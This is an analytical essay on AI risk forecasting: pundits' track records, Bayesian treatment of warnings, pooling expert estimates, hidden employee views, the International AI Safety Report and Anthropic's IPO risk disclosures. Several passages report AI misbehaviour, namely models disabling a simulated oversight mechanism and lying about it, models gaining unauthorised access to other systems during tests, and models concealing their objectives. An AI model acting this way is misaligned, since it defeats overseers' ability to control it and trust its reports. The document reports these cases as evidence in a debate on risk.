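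Eliezer Yudkowsky has the longest record of any prominent pessimist. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI policy, collected some of his failed forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. A couple of years later he thought his own small institute might build a superintelligent AI by about 2010. In 2008 he argued that a small team could make a sudden leap to superintelligent AI without huge amounts of computing power. Progress since then has instead come largely from companies spending billions on computers.

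Garfinkel takes AI risk seriously himself. He was objecting to people who adopted Yudkowsky's very high estimates out of respect for him. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first of these predictions, and he later disowned much of his early writing. Garfinkel was also looking for mistakes, so his list can't show how often Yudkowsky was right. But in each mistake Yudkowsky expected an extreme change too soon or too suddenly, which is a good reason to discount his dates.

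In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano publicly forecast whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expected more gradual progress, gave 8%, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. An AI did reach that standard, so Christiano's Brier score is about 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is at most about 0.71, where lower is better. Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate, but he also thought the result was unlikely, and a single surprising event can't show that his general theory is better.

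Geoffrey Hinton made his best-known error as an optimist. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would obviously read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025, American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI did become good at finding particular problems in scans, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and hospitals must consider regulation and lawsuits. This mistake, which is the one Tichy described, is a reason to be cautious about Hinton's predictions of how quickly AI will change society, but less of a reason to doubt his descriptions of what neural networks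 can learn.

Sceptics have made equally confident mistakes in the other direction. In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun said that a language model, even "GPT-5000", could never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. About a year later, ordinary chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun can reply that giving the right answer isn't the same as understanding the physical world, but then he needs another test, which his critics can fairly ask him to name in advance.

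Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one or two. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched them on the institute's own test. On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

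Human forecasters may still be slightly ahead of AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems and found the humans ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In the spring of 2025 the humans had led by about 20 points. Silver's estimate already looks much too long. The forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future had also doubted that language models could compete. He says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he has changed his mind, though by then he was working with a company that makes AI forecasters.

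On these records, neither camp has always been right. Several of the pessimists' errors, like Hinton's, came from expecting things too early. The sceptics erred by naming things AI couldn't do, which it then did within a year or two. Since about 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated what AI can do and overestimated how quickly jobs and institutions will change.

### Why speed doesn't settle the danger

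A successful prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories predicted something else. The pessimists were right about fast progress, but Cowen also expected fast progress in AI forecasting, and he didn't predict that AI would kill anyone. The correct prediction of fast progress therefore can't favour a theory of catastrophe over his.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that forecasters in the persuasion tournament agreed significantly more about near-term AI results than about AI risk. If two forecasters expect nearly the same AI test scores, the actual scores can't show which of them is right about extinction.

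Fast progress still matters because almost everyone thinks it makes a catastrophe more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives an expert panel's estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will have caused the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Both optimistic and pessimistic panellists thought speed was dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

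Suppose someone accepts both figures and thinks the slow and fast futures are equally likely, so her overall estimate is 6%. If she then learns for certain that the fast future is coming, her estimate rises to 10%. She would be wrong to ignore such a large increase, but the same news also doubles the chance she gives to a fast future without such a catastrophe, from 45% to 90%. To go much above 10%, she would need evidence about something other than speed, for example that methods for controlling AI fail as the models become more capable.

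The panel has so far underestimated the speed of AI progress, which is a reason to give its fast scenario more weight than its members do, but not to raise their 10%. They could have misjudged computing power and investment and still be right, or even too gloomy, about what people would do with powerful AI. The same breakthrough can bring both harms and benefits closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the panel's next survey, which forecast more than a million fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year rise in life expectancy if progress is fast.

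*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Good AI forecasters may not fix this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done much worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another, than on ordinary ones. How much a safety law would reduce the risk of extinction is a conditional question, and people may not be much better at answering those.

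The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been more accurate about the speed of AI progress, but their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 will still be untested.

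## How dismissal can distort an estimate of risk

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction against the outcome, so listeners have to decide how much a warning should change their own estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, shows when discounting a warning is justified and when it biases the estimate.

### What a suspect warning is worth

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 2% chance of disaster means odds of 2 to 98, and

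odds after the warning = odds before × *P*(warning if there is danger) / *P*(warning if there is no danger)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 2% chance that AI is dangerous, then hears a warning from one of three engineers. Each engineer has an 80% chance of giving the warning if AI is dangerous, but they differ in how likely they are to give it if AI is safe.

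| Engineer | Chance of warning if there is danger | Chance of warning if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter, who has found that fear sells | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 2% |
| Worrier, who is easily alarmed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 4% |
| Checker, who rarely raises a false alarm | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 14% |

The promoter's warning contains no information about AI, so the listener is right to ignore it. But her estimate should still be 2%, because suspicion of his motives can lower the warning's likelihood ratio only to 1, which means no change.

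The warning should lower the listener's estimate below 2% only if it is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one. This could happen if a company whose product really threatened everyone kept quiet, as tobacco companies did about cancer, while a company with a harmless product boasted about its power. If the chance of a warning were 0.4 with danger and 0.8 without it, the estimate should drop to about 1%. Anyone who thinks the labs behave like this has to defend those numbers, and they don't fit someone like Coxon, who gave up shares before he spoke. A bad argument can also lower the estimate. If the listener expected the best-informed pessimists to describe a convincing route to disaster and they can't, their failure is evidence about the danger as well as about them.

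Partial suspicion justifies a larger discount than one might expect. Suppose the listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to be the promoter or the checker. The chance of hearing the warning in a safe world is then 0.45, the average of 0.8 and 0.1. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so her estimate rises only to 3.5% instead of 14%. A sceptic who gives little weight to a lab's statements may therefore be reasoning well.

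The discount becomes a bias when it is larger than the evidence about the speaker supports. A listener who treats the checker like the promoter keeps her risk estimate at 2% when it should be 14%. Smaller mistakes also add up. Five worriers who reached their views separately should raise her estimate from 2% to about 40%, but it stays at 2% if she ignores each of them because one worrier hardly matters.

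She can also count the same objection twice. Suppose she got her 2% by looking at past technologies that people had called catastrophic and finding that one in fifty proved to be. Every technology in that record came with a warning, so the 2% already accounts for how often such warnings are wrong. If she then discounts Christiano's reasons because "such warnings are usually wrong", she is counting the earlier false alarms against him a second time. For the same reason, she shouldn't raise the 2% just because somebody has warned about AI, but only if something distinguishes this warning from the earlier ones.

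### Ten colleagues with one argument

If each worrier's view doubles the odds, ten who reached their views separately would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the listener's estimate of the risk from 2% to 95%. But if nine of them are repeating an argument they heard from the tenth, they would repeat it whether or not it was sound. The ten together then provide about as much evidence as one, and her estimate should rise only to 4%.

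*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Two experts each see it land heads once, and each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. If they watched the same toss, the right combined estimate is also two thirds. If they watched different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right estimate rises to three quarters. The experts give the same estimates in both cases, so combining them correctly requires knowing whether they saw the same toss.

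Warnings from engineers at one lab are only partly independent. The engineers have read the same essays and talk to each other all day, but they work on different parts of the models, and some tried to refute the argument before accepting it. A warning from someone who tried and failed to refute it adds more evidence than one from someone who only heard it from others. A listener can judge how much another warning adds by asking whether the speaker would have given it without hearing the others. The same question applies to reassurance, since Pinker's objection is still a single objection when ten people repeat it.

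### Averaging a panel that disagrees

Officials and journalists usually collect estimates from several people and summarise them. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes an older paper's point that "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information", which means an official has to interpret an expert's figure but need not adopt it. The method of combining the figures is part of that interpretation and can change the answer more than any single expert does.

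Suppose five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 13.2% and their median is 5%. A third summary, the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 3.5%. To calculate it, we turn each answer into odds, multiply the five together, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability.

| Answers included | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
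| All five | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Without the 50% | 4.0% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Without the 0.1% | 16.5% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Without either | 5.3% | 5% | 3.7% |

The mean makes sense if only one of the five experts understands the problem and nobody knows which one. It is also the most popular method, according to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. The median protects against extreme estimates by ignoring how far they are from the others. The geometric mean treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 10%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that it is exactly right when the experts are all repeating the same evidence.

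If the organiser leaves out the expert who said 50% because he sounds like a crank, the mean falls by more than two thirds and the geometric mean by more than half, though nobody has answered his argument. The organiser can then truthfully tell a minister that the remaining experts average 4%. Yet the expert who said 0.1% is the more extreme of the two when their answers are compared as odds, because his is less than a fiftieth of the median, while the 50% answer is only 19 times the median. He is also less likely to lose his place on the panel, because a very low number sounds like common sense.

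A fairer organiser would drop the highest and lowest answers under a rule she had set before seeing any of them. This removes typing errors, jokes and protest answers from both ends without requiring her to decide who is a crank. Trimming matters especially for the geometric mean. If the lowest expert had said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall from 3.5% to 0.9%, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. A single answer of exactly zero, which some superforecasters gave in the persuasion tournament, would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers.

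Trimming both the highest and lowest answers still lowers the mean from 13.2% to 5.3%, because the 50% answer alone contributes ten of the 13.2 points. The person who gave an outlying answer may also be the only one who has noticed something. The organiser should therefore publish the full list of answers beside the trimmed figure, so that readers can see the effect of trimming.

Forecasting researchers often apply another correction, which can go badly wrong here. Each forecaster usually has only part of the available information, so averages tend to be too cautious, and researchers push them away from 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that a small push of this kind is more likely to help than to harm. For a panel on AI catastrophe, the push is towards zero. Squaring the odds, a strong version of the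 correction, reduces the 3.5% to about 0.13%.

That calculation assumes that the experts began at even odds and that their evidence lowered their estimate. If they began at 2%, their evidence raised their estimate on balance, and the same correction should raise the 3.5% to about 6%. The two results differ by a factor of more than 40. Surveys of AI risk generally record only people's current estimates, so nobody knows which way to correct the published figures.

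### What happens before anyone adds up the answers

The risk estimates that reach ministers and newspapers come from people who entered the field, stayed in it, chose to speak and had their views counted. Each step can make the group look more or less worried than it is.

Worried people tend to choose safety work, which makes safety specialists more pessimistic than AI researchers as a whole. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers are very worried, and 20% of them move into safety, compared with 1% of the others. The safety field then has 20 very worried members and nine others, so 69% of safety specialists are very worried, compared with 10% of all the researchers. People who think nobody should build advanced AI may avoid the field, which would make the results of AI researcher surveys too optimistic. People who expect AI progress to stall have little reason to join a leading lab, so staff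 there probably expect more powerful AI than researchers elsewhere do, and therefore more danger or more benefit.

When worried researchers leave a lab, its staff look less worried as a group. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon called on other lab employees to follow his lead. If 30 of a lab's 100 researchers are worried, ten of those 30 leave, and three of their ten replacements are worried, concern in a staff survey would fall from 30% to 23% without anyone having changed their mind. The ten who left may meanwhile talk to reporters, so the public would hear more pessimism while measured concern at the lab falls.

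Money discourages many employees who stay from speaking out. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. Employees who own shares have a reason not to say anything that could lead to strict regulation. This probably hides some pessimism, though employees who think fear impresses investors have the opposite incentive.

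Contracts can silence employees after they leave a company. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, refused to sign. OpenAI then said it would not take anyone's shares away and released former employees from the promise. While such terms applied, they mainly hid pessimism, but they could also have hidden the view that OpenAI exaggerated the danger, since saying so would have been criticism too.

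Social pressure can keep people quiet even when no contract does. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes "preference falsification", in which people misrepresent what they want because of what they think others will accept. They also tend to hide the facts and reasons behind their preferences, so the public doesn't hear those either. Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

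The number of employees who speak publicly can be a misleading guide to how many are worried. Suppose all ten employees at a lab are worried. One will speak whatever happens, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the employee who was waiting for one colleague decides to wait for two, only one person ever speaks. Outsiders would see a revolt in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second, although the employees believe the same things in both. The rush of support for Coxon from other insiders could have been a chain of this kind.

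Preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their views to fit in, hides whichever view is unpopular in a group. Among investors the unpopular view is worry about AI, but inside a lab it may be doubt about the danger, which a wave of public warnings makes harder to voice.

Non-response could distort risk estimates in either direction. Lists of p(doom) estimates include only people willing to name a figure, and sceptics often refuse, which inflates the average. LeCun, for instance, has said only that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out. Safety researchers are also keener to answer surveys, and a few wrote to AI Impacts to check that colleagues who shared their interest had received an invitation. However, researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented among respondents, which hides pessimism if Coxon is right about them.

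Almost no one has measured these effects directly. Nobody seems to have compared what a representative group of lab employees believe in private with what they say in public, or measured how far dismissal has changed an official estimate. Anyone who claims that the true level of concern is much higher or lower than the published one is guessing the size of several effects that partly cancel out.

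Researchers could measure the largest gap with a method they already use for sensitive subjects such as drug use. Each employee secretly flips a coin before answering the question "Do you put the chance of extinction at 10% or more?" She says yes if the coin lands heads and answers honestly if it lands tails. Her employer can't tell whether a yes is her real opinion. But if 65% of the staff say yes, about 50 points come from the people who got heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 30% of the staff hold the view. A lab could run this survey in an afternoon. People who distrust their employer might still lie, though, and the result would be imprecise with only a few hundred employees.

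### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments asked for at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, is the nearest thing to an official scientific assessment of AI risk. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. According to the report, expert opinion on the likelihood of this "varies greatly". Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others consider them likely enough to merit attention because the harm could be so severe.

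Bengio and colleagues examine the pessimists' concerns rather than dismiss them, asking whether AI systems could undermine human control, whether they would tend to, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity. They cite a laboratory test in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face break-in, they also wrote that current systems could not act on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control.

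The section gives no probability. It lists "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in the evidence and describes the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as unusually ambiguous. Leaving out a number avoids false precision, but it also leaves readers to supply their own. The phrase "varies greatly" fits a range from 0.01% to 1% as well as one from 1% to 50%. A minister who already thinks the idea is silly can read the section and keep his estimate at zero. Bengio writes in the foreword that the team drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for more specific scenarios and forecasts, so the team doesn't object to forecasts in principle. It could have printed the spread of survey answers on extinction with a warning about the weaknesses of that evidence.

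The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described three groups of experts: those who considered loss of control implausible, those who considered it "likely to occur", and those who saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. The 2026 section no longer lists the second group separately. This resembles dropping the 50% estimate from a panel of five while keeping the 0.1% estimate. The change may only be tidier editing, since anyone who thinks a disaster is likely also thinks it likely enough to merit attention. But someone who reads only the newer section will not learn that some experts had thought loss of control likely.

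The drafting process may encourage such wording. A panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations reviewed the drafts, as did AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The senior advisers include Hinton, who thinks 10% is not unreasonable, and Narayanan, who has accused people of using long-term fears as a diversion. The writers had full discretion over the text, but a statement that experts disagree is easier to defend to all these people than any figure.

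The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that, with so little research on loss of control, expert opinion can offer guidance but "cannot replace research". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that the disagreement calls for better methods of assessing the risk. That is a sound response to a panel whose answers run from 0.1% to 50%, and better than choosing whichever end seems more respectable, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide before the research is finished.

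### Anthropic's share prospectus

Companies must tell investors what could go wrong before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, seven weeks after Coxon resigned. It warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the prospectus as adding that people have raised such concerns "both within our organization" and outside it.

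Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words of them, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, and calls the document unusually candid. The length is poor evidence of how worried Anthropic is. Shareholders can sue a company that failed to mention a risk, so lawyers tend to list everything. The 93 pages also cover competition, staff turnover and the cost of computing power. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words for its risk factors.

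Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It also said that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned that models are getting better at concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure whether they are aligned. Statements like these could drive away customers and invite regulation, so they are more credible than a general remark about existential risk.

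In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who has long warned about extinction, takes nearly the opposite view from Mills. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". Both judgments are reasonable, because Mills compares the document with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September the company answered Coxon by pointing to its safety tests and scaling policy, while Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%. Press accounts of the prospectus mention a concern within the organisation but give neither Hubinger's estimate nor his name.

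Nolan cites Amodei's range of 10% to 25%, taken from elsewhere, as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is narrower than what Amodei has said. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that when he gave the 25% figure in September 2025, he meant things going "really, really badly", which included severe misuse and the destabilising of society as well as threats to human existence. To publish its chief executive's figure, Anthropic's lawyers would have had to decide which of these outcomes it covered.

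There is also an innocent reason to leave out a probability of extinction. The risk section is about harm to shareholders, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes several warnings that end with the effect on "our business". A probability of extinction wouldn't help an investor choose between Anthropic and a brewery, because extinction would make both worthless. The chance that an accident at any AI company will lead to a crackdown would help, because a crackdown would hurt Anthropic but not the brewery. The prospectus does discuss that risk.

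The missing number and the 93 pages are therefore poor evidence of whether Anthropic's staff are calm or panicked. Hubinger's post is better evidence of at least one senior employee's opinion.
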